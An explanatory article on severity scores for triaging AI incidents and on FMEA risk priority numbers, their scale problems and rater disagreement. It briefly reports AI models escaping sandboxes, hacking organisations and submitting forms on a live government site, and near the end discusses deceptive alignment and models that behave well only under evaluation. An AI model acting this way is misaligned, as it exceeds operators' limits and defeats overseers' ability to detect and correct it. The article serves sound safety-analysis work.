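# Severity scores for triaging AI incidents: how multi-factor schemes work and where they misrank

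## How a severity score orders a queue of AI incidents

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system harms someone, or gets out of its operator's control in a way that could have led to harm. Companies, regulators and public databases collect reports of these events, often more than staff can investigate at once. Triage, a word from emergency medicine, means deciding which reports to investigate first.

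A severity score is a common tool for triage. One or more raters rate each incident on a few factors, such as how badly it hurt people and how many people it reached. A rule combines those ratings into a single number or level, and investigators start with the incidents rated most severe. Engineers have long ranked possible machine failures this way, hospitals grade medication errors, and security teams score software flaws. The schemes for AI incidents are newer and borrow a lot from these.

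AI incidents need ranking because there are so many of them. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, cites unnamed sources who put the number under investigation by OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers in the tens of thousands. In these incidents, the companies' most advanced models took steps that an outside evaluator would consider problematic, such as getting past guardrails, escaping a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) or hijacking a website. The companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many incidents. As far as anyone knows, most did no real-world harm. A few do reach outsiders, and finding them takes work. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic went through more than 141,000 evaluation runs to find three incidents in which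 its models had hacked other organisations.

The US government advises developers of advanced AI agents to establish "severity scoring" as part of their preparations for incidents. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as running code or sending messages.) The advice appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). The guidance lists incident severity scores among its areas for future work, so the method seems to be unsettled. There is also no agreed standard for what counts as serious. Discussions in 2024 ended without one, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, and legal definitions can differ between jurisdictions.

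### Severity, risk and priority

Severity is how bad the harm is, regardless of how likely it is to happen or recur. Risk combines severity with likelihood. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), an OECD paper, gives the example of a chemical plant, where the risk from an explosion is greater if many people live nearby because the consequences would be worse, even though an explosion is no more likely. Once an incident has happened, the likelihood that matters is usually the chance of it happening again, in the same system or another with the same fault.

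Priority is an incident's place in the queue. It depends mostly on severity or risk, but other factors can reasonably affect it. Investigators may take a moderate incident first because the harm is continuing or because the logs they need will be gone in a month. They may postpone a severe one because nobody can do anything more about it this week. A score that omits these factors can still be useful if the people using it keep the omission in mind.

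In practice, people use the word "severity" loosely. The *AI Security Severity Index (AISSI)*, from the security vendor PointGuard AI, takes 15 per cent of its score from exploitability, which ranges from a theoretical weakness to attacks already under way. Exploitability is closer to likelihood than to severity, so by the definitions above the index is partly a measure of risk.

### Harm that happened and harm that could have

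Realised harm is the harm an incident has caused. Potential harm is the worst harm the same failure could credibly have caused, or could still cause. A near miss could have caused serious harm but did not, so a rater who looks only at realised harm will rate it low.

A case from 2026 shows how far apart realised and potential harm can be. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a test in which an Anthropic model had to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there. The department processed none of them, so the realised harm was close to nil. To rate the potential harm, a rater has to choose between two accurate descriptions of the failure. If the failure is "sends junk to a visa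 office", the worst credible outcome is some wasted staff time. If it is "replaces a broken test system with the live one, without asking", the worst outcome depends on which live system the next agent finds, and that could be a payment system or a hospital's.

Realised harm seems the more reliable of the two because investigators can check it, but they can only count the harm they know about when they rate the incident. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and according to Hoefer, the company didn't detect it until late September.

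Official definitions draw this line in different places. Perset and Aranda reserve "AI incident" for events that led to actual harm. Events that could plausibly have led to harm, including near misses, are "AI hazards". NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent took significant actions that nobody had instructed and that compromised the limits its operator had set, even if nobody outside the company was affected. Their "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. If an agent breaks out of its sandbox, touches nothing and gets caught, the event is therefore a hazard in the OECD's terms and an incident in those of the US agencies. Comparing two counts of "incidents" requires knowing which definition each uses.

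### What a rating from 1 to 5 means

Most severity schemes use ordinal scales, whose levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. For example, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies publicly reported incidents, rates harm from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. The labels could be letters or any other five increasing numbers.

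On an interval scale, equal steps represent equal differences, but the zero point is arbitrary. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as money, hours or number of people, has both equal steps and a true zero, so 20 hours is twice as long as 10.

Converting dollar losses to ordinal ratings discards how much larger one loss is than another. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions a $25.6 million scam that AI systems helped to carry out. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists a $13,000 extortion scam that reportedly used an AI-generated voice, one of the new entries in the AI Incident Database, a public index of harms and near harms from AI. The larger scam is nearly 2,000 times the size of the smaller. If a rater gives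 the two scams a 4 and a 2 for financial harm, the order is right, but multiplying by those ratings treats the larger scam as only twice the size of the smaller.

The type of scale limits what a scheme can sensibly do with its ratings:

- Sorting incidents by one rating needs only an ordinal scale.
- Adding ratings needs fixed distances, and also some reason to think that one step on the first scale is worth one step on the second (or whatever the weights imply).
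- Multiplying needs ratio scales, because a product depends on where zero is.

### Rules for combining ratings

An aggregation rule turns several ratings into one rank. The simplest rules add or multiply the ratings. Engineers who multiply three ratings call the result a risk priority number. Sums are often weighted. For example, PointGuard AI adds five weighted ratings, with business impact making up 25 per cent of the total and exploitability and dependence on suppliers 15 per cent each. Some schemes, such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System for software flaws, use a longer formula.

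Other rules avoid arithmetic. One takes the worst single rating and ignores the rest. An MIT chart does this, showing each incident's highest severity rating across all categories of harm. This rule needs only an ordinal scale for each category and the assumption that a 4 for one kind of harm is about as bad as a 4 for another. Another rule sorts incidents by harm first and uses the next rating only to break ties. In a decision tree, the rater answers a series of questions, and the answers determine the priority level. Any scheme can also have an escalation gate, a yes-or-no condition that raises an incident's priority whatever its other ratings. One possible gate is whether an agent left its authorised environment.

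Many schemes finish by dividing the scores into severity bands, which are named ranges such as High or Critical. Instructions such as "call someone tonight" are easier to attach to bands than to scores. But bands hide every difference between scores in the same band, and they exaggerate small differences between scores on either side of a boundary.

### Five incidents in one queue

The incidents below are invented examples. A rater scores each from 1 to 5 on three scales. Harm is the worst harm each affected party could credibly suffer, reach is how many parties the incident affects, and recurrence is how likely it is to happen again.

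| Incident | Harm | Reach | Recurrence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a chatbot misstates a shop's refund terms | 2 | 4 | 5 | 40 |
| B: an agent enters another firm's systems, with little damage so far | 5 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| C: one report of a chatbot deepening a user's distress | 2 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| D: a dangerous dose recommendation puts one person in hospital | 4 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| E: a service leaks its users' chat logs | 3 | 4 | 3 | 36 |

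Multiplying the factor scores gives the order A, E, B, D, C. The refund chatbot comes first, well ahead of the break-in and the hospital case. Most people would probably find this odd, though it isn't absurd, because the refund error affects many customers and will continue until somebody fixes it.

Other rules give other queues from the same ratings:

| Rule | Order |
|---|---|
| Product | A, E, B, D, C |
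| Plain sum | A, E, B, then C and D tied |
| Sum with harm counted twice | B, then A and E tied, D, C |
| Harm first, ties broken by reach | B, D, E, A, C |
| Worst single rating | A, B and C tied, then D and E tied |
| Decision tree: harm of 4 or more, then reach of 4 or more, then the rest | B and D, then A and E, then C |

The worst-single-rating line is a misuse of that rule. C's 5 for recurrence is the only reason it ties with the break-in, and a 5 for "will happen again" is not comparable with a 5 for "catastrophic". The rule makes more sense when the ratings cover several kinds of harm, which is how MIT applies it.

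There is a real argument for multiplying. The harm to each party, times the number of parties, times the probability of a repeat, gives the expected harm of the next occurrence. That's a sensible thing to rank by, and it works when all three inputs are true quantities. Say the refund error costs each of 10,000 customers $200 and has a 90 per cent chance of recurring. The expected loss is $1.8 million. Say a repeat of the break-in would cost three parties $10 million each, and has a 10 per cent chance of happening. That comes to $3 million, and B now ranks above A. The same multiplication on the 1-to-5 ratings gave A twice B's score. (These dollar figures are as invented as the incidents. Others would put A first, and the ratings alone can't settle which is right.)

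The order of the queue depends on the numbers used to label the harm levels. Since the harm scale is ordinal, its levels could be labeled 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 instead of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The order of the levels and the raters' judgments would stay the same, but the products would become 200 for A, 40,000 for B, 50 for C, 3,000 for D and 1,200 for E. B would come first and A fourth, which happens to be the same queue as ranking by harm first.

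Reach times recurrence is 20 for A and 4 for B, so A ranks ahead as long as the label for harm level 5 is less than five times the label for level 2. It is two and a half times on the usual scale, which puts A first, and a thousand times on the relabelled scale, which puts B first. Whoever first assigned the numbers 1 to 5 to the descriptions of harm decided how many misled customers outweigh a break-in, quite possibly without thinking of it as a decision.

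Even if the five levels of harm were evenly spaced, the ranking by product would still depend on where the numbering starts. If the designer numbers the levels 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, A's product becomes 1 × 4 × 5 = 20 and E's becomes 2 × 4 × 3 = 24, so E overtakes A.

Ranking by harm first avoids these problems because it never uses the labels as quantities. But it uses reach only to break ties and ignores recurrence, so an incident that seriously hurts one person always comes before one that moderately hurts a million. Some people will accept that as a moral position, but a triage team that adopts the rule because it is simple also adopts that position.

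### Changing what the ratings describe

Changing what raters are asked to rate can move an incident further in the queue than changing the scoring rule.

If raters score B, the break-in, on realised harm, its harm score drops from 5 to 1 because the agent has done little damage so far. The product drops from 20 to 4, and B goes to the bottom of the queue. Ranking by harm first also puts it last. Under either rule, B's place depends on whether the form defines harm as "harm caused" or "worst credible harm".

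Rating realised harm and rating potential harm each have advantages. Realised harm takes less guesswork to rate, and using it stops raters from giving a 5 to everything that involves an agent with internet access. But if most of the incidents in the AI companies' queue did no known harm, a scale of realised harm would put most of them on its lowest level and couldn't rank them against each other. It would also bury near misses, which investigators can learn from before anyone is harmed. Hoefer argues that an accident shows what failed once, while near misses can help show what nearly fails repeatedly. One solution is to rate both kinds of harm and keep the ratings separate. Perset and Aranda use a similar approach, with one set of categories for actual harm (incident, serious incident, disaster) and another for potential harm (hazard, serious hazard).

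C is a single report of a chatbot deepening someone's distress, and its product of 10 puts it last. Suppose thousands of similar reports arrive about the same chatbot. If the team scores them one at a time, each gets a 10, and the team may never open any of them. If the team instead assesses them together as one incident, which is known as clustering, reach rises from 1 to 5, the product rises to 50, and C moves from last place to first. Ranking by harm first lifts the cluster only to fourth, just above the refund chatbot, and further reports can't move it higher because the harm to each user is still a 2.

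Perset and Aranda allow for this sort of build-up. They define an incident as an event, a circumstance or a "series of events", partly so that an accumulation of smaller incidents can count as a serious one. Their definition can't settle which reports belong together, so somebody has to decide. Among the entries Atherton lists for May to July 2026, one covers reports that the automated moderation system of Discord, a chat platform, wrongly banned more than 8,000 users, while more than a dozen cover fake or manipulated media about Kosovo's politics. There are good editorial reasons for both choices, but anyone who scored the database entry by entry would be counting very different things as one incident each.

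The number of reports is also a poor guide to how often something happens. Atherton warns that the clusters in the database partly reflect what its editors chose to research. The Kosovo group, for example, came from a deliberate search of local news coverage. To give a rate, a count must also be divided by exposure, which usually means how much people use the system. A thousand reports about a chatbot with a billion users may be a lower rate than ten about one with five thousand. Good exposure figures are hard to find, and the substitutes can mislead. Incident reports in the AI Incident Database rose 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth (2026) in TIME. The OECD, whose own monitor draws on news articles, notes that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share depends on how much news is written about AI, so it can't show whether AI has become safer to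 use.

### Whether two raters would give the same score

The order of the queue also depends on who rates the incidents. If a second rater gives A a 4 for recurrence where the first gave a 5, A's product falls from 40 to 32 and the chat-log leak goes first. If the second rater gives B a 3 for both reach and recurrence, its product rises to 45 and the break-in goes first. Each of these ratings differs from the first rater's by only one level, and both raters may have read the same report with equal care. Neither disagreement changes the order when incidents are ranked by harm first, but under that method a rater who gives B a 3 for harm moves it from first place to third.

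Inter-rater reliability is how closely different people agree when they rate the same case. The obvious measure is the percentage of cases on which they agree, and it can flatter a scheme badly. Suppose two raters go through the same 100 incidents and mark each one as serious or not serious:

| | Second rater: serious | Second rater: not serious |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: serious | 10 | 5 |
| First rater: not serious | 10 | 75 |

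The two raters agree on 85 of 100 incidents. But both say "not serious" most of the time, so they would agree often even if they never read the reports. The first rater marks 15 per cent of incidents as serious and the second marks 20 per cent. If each assigned these ratings at random in those proportions, they would both say "serious" on 3 incidents (0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03) and "not serious" on 68 (0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68), which is 71 per cent agreement by chance alone.

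Kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the largest amount of agreement beyond chance that was possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}} = \frac{0.85 - 0.71}{1 - 0.71} \approx 0.48$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, so these raters were about halfway between the two. The incidents that matter for triage are the 25 that at least one rater called serious, and the table shows that the raters agreed on only 10 of them.

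Kappa depends on how common each answer is. If both raters had called half of the incidents serious, chance agreement would be 50 per cent, and the same 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. It is therefore risky to compare kappas from two collections of incidents with very different shares of serious cases. For scales with more than two levels, weighted kappa counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 as smaller than one between 1 and 5. This is reasonable, but somebody has to choose how much smaller, which means assigning distances between levels that the scale did not define.

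### Four questions for any scheme

The same questions apply whether a scheme grades hospital errors or AI agents:

1. What do the ratings describe? They may cover realised or potential harm, one report or a cluster, severity alone or severity mixed with likelihood.
2. How does the scheme combine them, and does its rule need more from the scales than the scales can give?
3. Do different raters give the same case the same score?
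4. What has anyone checked the score against?

The fourth is separate from the third, since two raters can agree perfectly on a useless score. For a software flaw, one can check the score against whether attackers later exploited the flaw. For an AI incident, one can check whether the failure happens again, whether a full investigation finds more harm than the first report did, or whether experienced investigators with the whole file rank the cases differently. The right check depends on what the ratings describe. A score for potential harm will match realised harm poorly even when the score is sound, because most near misses never turn into anything worse.

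## Failure mode and effects analysis: multiplying three ratings

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for listing the ways a product or process could fail and deciding which to fix first. The US armed forces wrote procedures for it in 1949. NASA's contractors used it in the 1960s on Apollo and other programmes. Ford introduced it to car-making in the 1970s, and hospitals adopted it in the early 1990s. Unlike incident triage, FMEA normally takes place before anything has gone wrong. Barsalou (2022) lists the usual occasions: a new product or process, a change to an existing one, or a change in how or where people use it.

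A team of people who know different parts of the process starts by drawing a map of its steps. For each step they write down the failure modes, which are the specific ways the step can go wrong, with the causes and effects of each. Then they rate every failure mode from 1 to 10 on three scales:

- Severity is how bad the effect would be.
- Occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen.
- Detection is how hard the failure is to catch before it does harm. A 10 means that catching it is close to impossible, so a high detection rating is bad news.

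The product of the three is the risk priority number, or RPN:

$$RPN = S \times O \times D$$

The product of the three ratings runs from 1 to 1,000, and the team looks for fixes to the failure modes with the highest values. *A practical guide to Failure Mode and Effects Analysis in health care* (Ashley, Armitage and Neary, 2010) advises a team new to the method to plan 10 to 15 hours of meetings, even for a narrow topic.

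The RPN scores risk rather than severity, because two of its three factors concern likelihood. Because its ratings are ordinal, their product isn't an expected harm, although it resembles one. Most of the RPN's problems follow from this.

### What multiplying does to the ratings

The standard critique comes from the engineer John Bowles, who presented it at a conference in 2003 and published it in a journal as *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* (2005). Three ratings from 1 to 10 can combine in 1,000 ways, but their products take only 120 distinct values, none of them a multiple of 11, for example. The values are close together at the bottom of the range and far apart at the top, where 1,000 is followed by 900, 810, 800, 729 and 720. Reducing a failure's score from 1,000 to 900 therefore looks like a large improvement, but it is the smallest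 one possible from the top score.

With so few values, very different failures tie. The values 60, 72 and 120 each arise from 24 different combinations of ratings. In *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, the statistician Wheeler (2011) calls the calculation "utter and complete nonsense" and works through the 15 combinations that give 360, using the rating criteria in the car industry's manual. One combination (10 × 9 × 4) is a hazardous failure that occurs without warning in about one vehicle in three, and that engineers have a moderately high chance of catching at the design stage. Another (4 × 9 × 10) is an equally common flaw in fit and finish that they cannot catch at that stage.

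The effect of one step on one scale also depends on the other two ratings. Raising severity by 1 adds O × D to the product, which can be anything from 1 to 100. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) gives two sets of ratings that both multiply to 192. Raising severity by 1 increases the product to 256 for ratings of 3, 8 and 8, but only to 216 for ratings of 8, 3 and 8. Bowles's remaining objection is that comparing two RPNs only makes sense if one knows how much extra difficulty of detection is equivalent to one step of severity, and nobody has defined such equivalences between the scales.

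An invented pair shows what this can do to a ranking:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drug pump delivers a possibly fatal overdose | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| The pump's screen freezes and delays a treatment | 4 | 4 | 3 | 48 |

The frozen screen ranks higher, which may be correct. If overdoses are very rare and an alarm catches nearly all of them, the screen might cause more harm over a year. But a one-point change in one rating would reverse the order. If the team rated detection of the overdose at 3 instead of 2, the overdose's RPN would rise to 60.

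Many teams also apply a cut-off. *A technology-specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, published in 2026, singled out RPNs of 100 or more for further evaluation, partly to keep the number of cases manageable. A failure of severity 10 falls below that cut-off for 23 of the 100 possible combinations of occurrence and detection ratings, while a failure of severity 4 reaches it for 48.

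*A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis* (Ahmed, Bossenberger and colleagues, 2021) reports how staff at two American cancer centres, in Detroit and Boston, rated 87 ways in which a radiation treatment could go wrong. In Detroit, treating the wrong patient had an average severity of 8.2, the second highest on the list, and an RPN of 13.8. Covering the patient with too many blankets had a severity of 3.6 and an RPN of 46.5. Using too many blankets made the top 20, which the hospitals took up first, but treating the wrong patient did not. The mix-up's RPN was low because the Detroit raters thought it was very unlikely to happen and almost certain to be caught in time. Whether the ranking is sound depends on how accurate those two guesses were.

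The same study shows that the product can greatly understate differences in the probabilities behind the ratings. One failure was programming the wrong treatment time. Detroit's radiation therapists, who run the machine, rated it 1.5 for occurrence, 8.5 for severity and 1 for detection, which gives an RPN of about 13. The hospital's physicists, who oversee safety, rated it 7, 10 and 6, which gives 420, about 33 times as high. On the scale's percentages, the therapists' ratings meant that the error occurred in 0.01 to 0.02 per cent of cases and that staff caught 99.99 per cent of those errors. The physicists' ratings meant that it occurred in 0.5 to 1 per cent of cases and that staff caught 95 per cent. Multiplying the chance of an error by the chance that staff miss it makes an uncaught error about 25,000 times as likely under the physicists' ratings as under the therapists'.

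When each step on a scale represents a several-fold increase, adding the ratings would track the true risk better than multiplying them. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), from a proton-therapy group, notes that its occurrence and detection scales are "highly non-linear" but still multiplies the ratings for consistency and convenience.

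### Whether separate teams get the same answer

The clearest test of reliability is Shebl's 2010 doctoral thesis, *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*. Shebl recruited two teams of doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other staff from two hospitals in the same English NHS trust. Both teams analysed the prescribing, giving and monitoring of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys or hearing. The teams had the same facilitator, ground rules and rating scales.

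The two teams mapped the process similarly but listed largely different failures. Each team found 50, and only 17 appeared on both lists. The teams gave none of those 17 the same risk priority number (RPN), and their top five failures were entirely different.

| Failure on both lists | First team's RPN | Second team's RPN |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient gets the drug | 12 | 168 |
| Nurse does not hear of a new prescription | 14 | 210 |
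| Wrong dose prescribed | 80 | 160 |
| Dose given at the wrong time | 100 | 576 |
| Nobody checks the test results | 168 | 280 |
| Total for all shared failures | 1,165 | 4,518 |

The second team's total is nearly four times the first's, and the two teams' rankings of the shared failures by RPN match only loosely. If one team had simply rated everything higher, the order could still have matched. The correlation between the rankings is about 0.4, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, and with 17 failures this correlation could be due to chance. Some of the gap may also reflect real differences between the hospitals, so the study probably overstates how much is due to the raters. It also compares only two teams.

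Ahmed and colleagues found something similar when hospitals in Detroit and Boston rated the same, longer list of 87 failures. Only 6 of the top 20 in Detroit were also in the top 20 in Boston. Two lists of 20 drawn at random from the 87 would share between four and five on average. Some disagreements make sense because the two hospitals work differently. A corrupted calculation spreadsheet came first in Boston but fifteenth by overall average in Detroit, where staff had more checks that might catch the error.

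Repeat ratings by the same people can be fairly stable. When the Detroit physicists rated the whole list again about two years later, 16 of their original top 20 were still in the top 20. But their RPNs fell by 33 points on average, which Ahmed and colleagues attribute partly to growing comfort with the machine. If familiarity lowers ratings, a team's scores could fall over time even though the hazard hasn't changed.

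Raters seem to disagree most about detection. At Singapore's national cancer centre, Koh, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time gated proton therapy*, had three physicists rate 96 failure modes and three radiation therapists rate about half of them. The physicists agreed well on severity, with intraclass correlations (a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect) between 0.83 and 0.95. They mostly agreed on detection too, but adding the therapists' ratings cut agreement on detection from 0.95 to 0.39 in one stage of treatment and from 0.89 to 0.30 in the other stage that both groups rated. The drop is large, though the figures are rough because each group had only three raters.

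Even within one team, the method of settling disagreements changes the result. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, had a team score 30 possible errors in chemotherapy twice, once by averaging private ratings and once by discussion. Almost three-fifths of the scores differed, and discussion put nearly twice as many errors above the cut-off for action. They favour discussion because it brings out the reasons behind each rating. That seems right, but teams should also record their disagreements. In the surface-guided radiotherapy analysis, two physicists scored the failures independently and the team then reached a consensus by discussion. It did not formally record how far apart the two had been, so later readers cannot tell which scores were contested.

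### Whether the ratings match what goes wrong

Shebl, Franklin and Barber also compared the two teams' work with the trust's own incident reports, which included 22 usable reports about the two antibiotics over three years. Thirteen described failures that at least one team had listed. The other nine described failures that neither team had listed, and seven of those concerned omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure.

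For the failures that did match, the teams' ratings were not clearly related to the ratings in the reports. Shebl's thesis gives correlations of −0.17 for severity and −0.09 for probability, neither statistically significant. (The 2012 article prints 0.42 and 0.77, which are the p-values from the thesis.) The teams mostly rated severity between 5 and 7, but every matched report recorded no harm or minor harm.

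The severity result is weaker evidence than it might seem. The teams rated potential harm and the staff who filed reports rated realised harm, so a gap would be expected even if both rated perfectly. The probability comparison is weak too, because staff report only a small share of errors. Shebl and colleagues cite a study in which a reporting system picked up about 6 per cent of the adverse events that a review of patient records found. The missing category is harder to explain away, and an RPN can't rank a failure that nobody wrote down.

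*A Statistical Evaluation of Risk Priority Numbers in Failure Modes and Effects Analysis* (Dean, 2003), an engineering dissertation, is more favourable to expert judgment. It concludes that expert opinion may adequately capture how the people who repair and maintain a system affect its chance of failing. That supports asking experts for an input to the score, but it doesn't justify multiplying the three ratings.

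### The defence that the discussion matters more

Many people who use FMEA accept most of these criticisms but say they miss the point. Several readers argued this in comments under Wheeler's column. One said that quarrels over scoring distract from the real task of thinking hard about the risks and what to do about them. Another called the RPN an aid to engineering judgment, and said that anything dangerous to human life gets attention whatever its score. Wheeler, who never uses the method, concedes that doing an FMEA before production can reveal something the engineers had overlooked. The 21 hospital staff interviewed for *Failure mode and effects analysis: views of hospital staff in the UK* found FMEA structured but subjective, and useful for bringing colleagues together. In *Prevention is better*, Goodrum and Varkey (2017) argue that health care should use it more.

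Some evidence supports them. Shebl's teams produced similar maps of the process, and a researcher who spent two weeks watching the wards found the same main steps. Ahmed and colleagues list 40 preventive measures for the top failures at the two hospitals, 11 of them new. The Detroit hospital, for instance, assigned a therapist solely to watch for patients moving during treatment. These look like real gains, though nobody measured whether errors fell.

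The trouble is that RPNs influence what teams discuss. The two hospitals used them to choose the failures on that list, so it included the one about blankets but not the one about the wrong patient. Shebl and colleagues also worry that a team may end up working to reduce its RPNs instead of protecting patients. They suggest keeping the meeting and dropping the scores, or at least no longer treating them as the goal.

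That is a good defence of FMEA as a planning exercise, such as a hospital ward reviewing one process, but it doesn't help much to justify using the RPN to sort a queue. Incident triage needs an order because a team with 10,000 reports can't discuss each one at length. Hospitals struggle to find time for even a handful of such discussions. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a six-month trial from 2026 in hospital care for children and adolescents, staff proposed 19 topics and completed 8, and lack of time prevented them from completing 7 of the other 11.

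### The car industry's replacement

Some engineers had long used their own workarounds for the RPN. One commenter under Wheeler's column sorts failures into three classes by severity and uses the RPN only within each class. Wheeler proposes rating each factor from 1 to 5 and writing the ratings side by side as a three-digit code, with severity first. A failure rated 5, 1 and 2 becomes 512 and outranks one rated 4, 5 and 5, which becomes 455. This gives each of the 125 possible combinations its own rank without multiplication.

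Like any harm-first rule, the code can rank a rare failure above a slightly less severe one that happens constantly. A commenter asked whether 799 or 811 is the higher risk on a longer scale. The code puts 811 first, though that failure almost never happens and is easy to catch, while 799 is nearly constant and nearly undetectable. Another reader gave an example from workplace safety. Working at 1,000 feet is more dangerous than working at 10 feet, but if the precautions at 1,000 feet are working and people are getting hurt at 10 feet 60 times a month, the money should probably go to the job at 10 feet.

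In 2019 the car industry dropped the RPN from its guidance. A joint handbook from the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American body, and the German car makers' association (VDA) replaced it with a lookup table. Teams still rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, but the table assigns each combination an Action Priority of High, Medium or Low. It gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. For a High, the team must either find a way to improve prevention or detection, or write down why the existing controls are good enough. It should do the same for a Medium, and may do so for a Low.

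A lookup table needs only ordinal scales, since its designers judged the combinations directly instead of letting multiplication do it. Some results differ sharply from the RPN's:

| Severity, occurrence, detection | RPN | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 4, 2 | 72 | High |
| 5, 5, 5 | 125 | Low |
| 10, 2, 2 (the overdose) | 40 | Low |
| 4, 4, 3 (the frozen screen) | 48 | Low |
| 10, 9, 4 (Wheeler's hazardous failure) | 360 | High |
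| 4, 9, 10 (Wheeler's fit-and-finish flaw) | 360 | High |

The first two rows show the reform working as intended, with the dangerous failure ranked well above the middling one. The other four show its limits. The overdose now ties with the frozen screen instead of ranking below it, and Wheeler's two failures are still tied. The table has only three outputs for 1,000 combinations, so most failures will tie with others. That is tolerable for deciding whether a team must act, which is the table's purpose, but a triage desk with 400 incidents rated High would need another rule to order them.

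Evidence on how well the table works appears to be thin. The table uses the same three ratings as the RPN, so disagreements about those ratings still affect the result. Grouping neighbouring ratings together often removes small disagreements, but not large ones. For example, the Detroit ratings for programming the wrong treatment time would produce a Low from the therapists' scores and a High from the physicists'. Whether separate teams would agree more often overall with the table is an open question that would take a study like Shebl's to answer.

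Not everyone has adopted the change. Relyence's *How to Assess Risk Using FMEA* (2020), a software vendor's guide, covers the RPN and Action Priority as alternatives, and the radiotherapy analyses from 2025 and 2026 all still multiply the three ratings.

### AI systems and the meaning of detection

People who work on AI safety have begun to use the method, so far more to list failures than to rank them. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists it among risk-management strategies for systems built on large language models. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a version called AI-FMEA, which links each failure mode to its typical causes, the signals that would reveal it and the controls that would limit it. Its failure modes include changes in the documents a system retrieves, unannounced changes to software interfaces, and staff trusting the output too readily.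 For systems with several agents, they also include communication failures between agents.

A table of that kind needs no arithmetic, but it can still miss whole categories of failure, as Shebl's teams missed omitted doses. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes this as a general problem for classical risk assessment, which assumes that analysts can identify most failure modes in advance. That assumption doesn't hold well for language models in open-ended settings.

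Language models can also help write the analysis. The 2025 review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* says they speed up drafting and suggest failures the team might not have known about. It also says their estimates of severity, occurrence and detection are inconsistent and that a person should check them. Human teams also give inconsistent estimates.

*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) applied FMEA to machine learning in radiotherapy and briefly questioned whether simply multiplying the ratings is meaningful. The question is more pressing for the example failure mode in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), deceptive alignment. A model with this failure appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, because its training rewarded outputs that fooled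 human reviewers. The paper describes the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low, and concludes that the "extreme criticality score" justifies significant investment.

On the standard scales, ratings of 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 10 for detection give an RPN of 200, which is lower than the 216 for a failure rated 6 on all three. The Action Priority table handles this case better and rates it High, but only if occurrence is at least 2. At an occurrence of 1, it gives a Low for any severity and detection ratings. For a failure that nobody has yet seen in practice, the choice between 1 and 2 is close to a guess. Raters can also misread the detection scale, because "Detection: extremely low" means a rating of 10. Entering 1 by mistake would reduce the RPN from 200 to 20.

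In a factory or a hospital, the detection rating estimates how often a later check, such as an inspection or a second nurse, would catch a failure. An AI system may have no such check. A pump that stops working sets off an alarm, but a language model that invents a legal citation produces text that looks just like a correct answer. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes this as failing in a way that masks the error. If most of a system's failures are silent, an honest team will rate most of them 9 or 10 for detection. The rating then hardly separates one failure from another, so the RPN orders them by severity times occurrence.

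The problem gets worse when a team bases both likelihood ratings, occurrence and detection, on the same observations. Teams usually judge occurrence by how often they have seen a failure, and they see fewer of the failures that are hard to detect. Suppose a failure of severity 8 should get a 6 for occurrence and a 9 for detection, for an RPN of 432. The team has noticed only a couple of cases, so it gives occurrence a 2. Its tests find nothing, so it concludes that its checks are good and gives detection a 3. The RPN is now 48, the same as the frozen screen's, because the team took the lack of observed failures as a reason to lower both ratings.

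Suppose a model can tell an evaluation from real use and misbehaves only in real use. Running more tests then makes the team more confident without showing how the model behaves in deployment. A low detection rating based on those tests understates the risk, which is the more harmful kind of error. The rating has to come from a check that does not depend on fooling the model, such as monitoring in deployment, or planting known failures and counting how many the monitors catch. Where no such check exists, it is safer to set detection at 10 and treat the occurrence rating as unknown.

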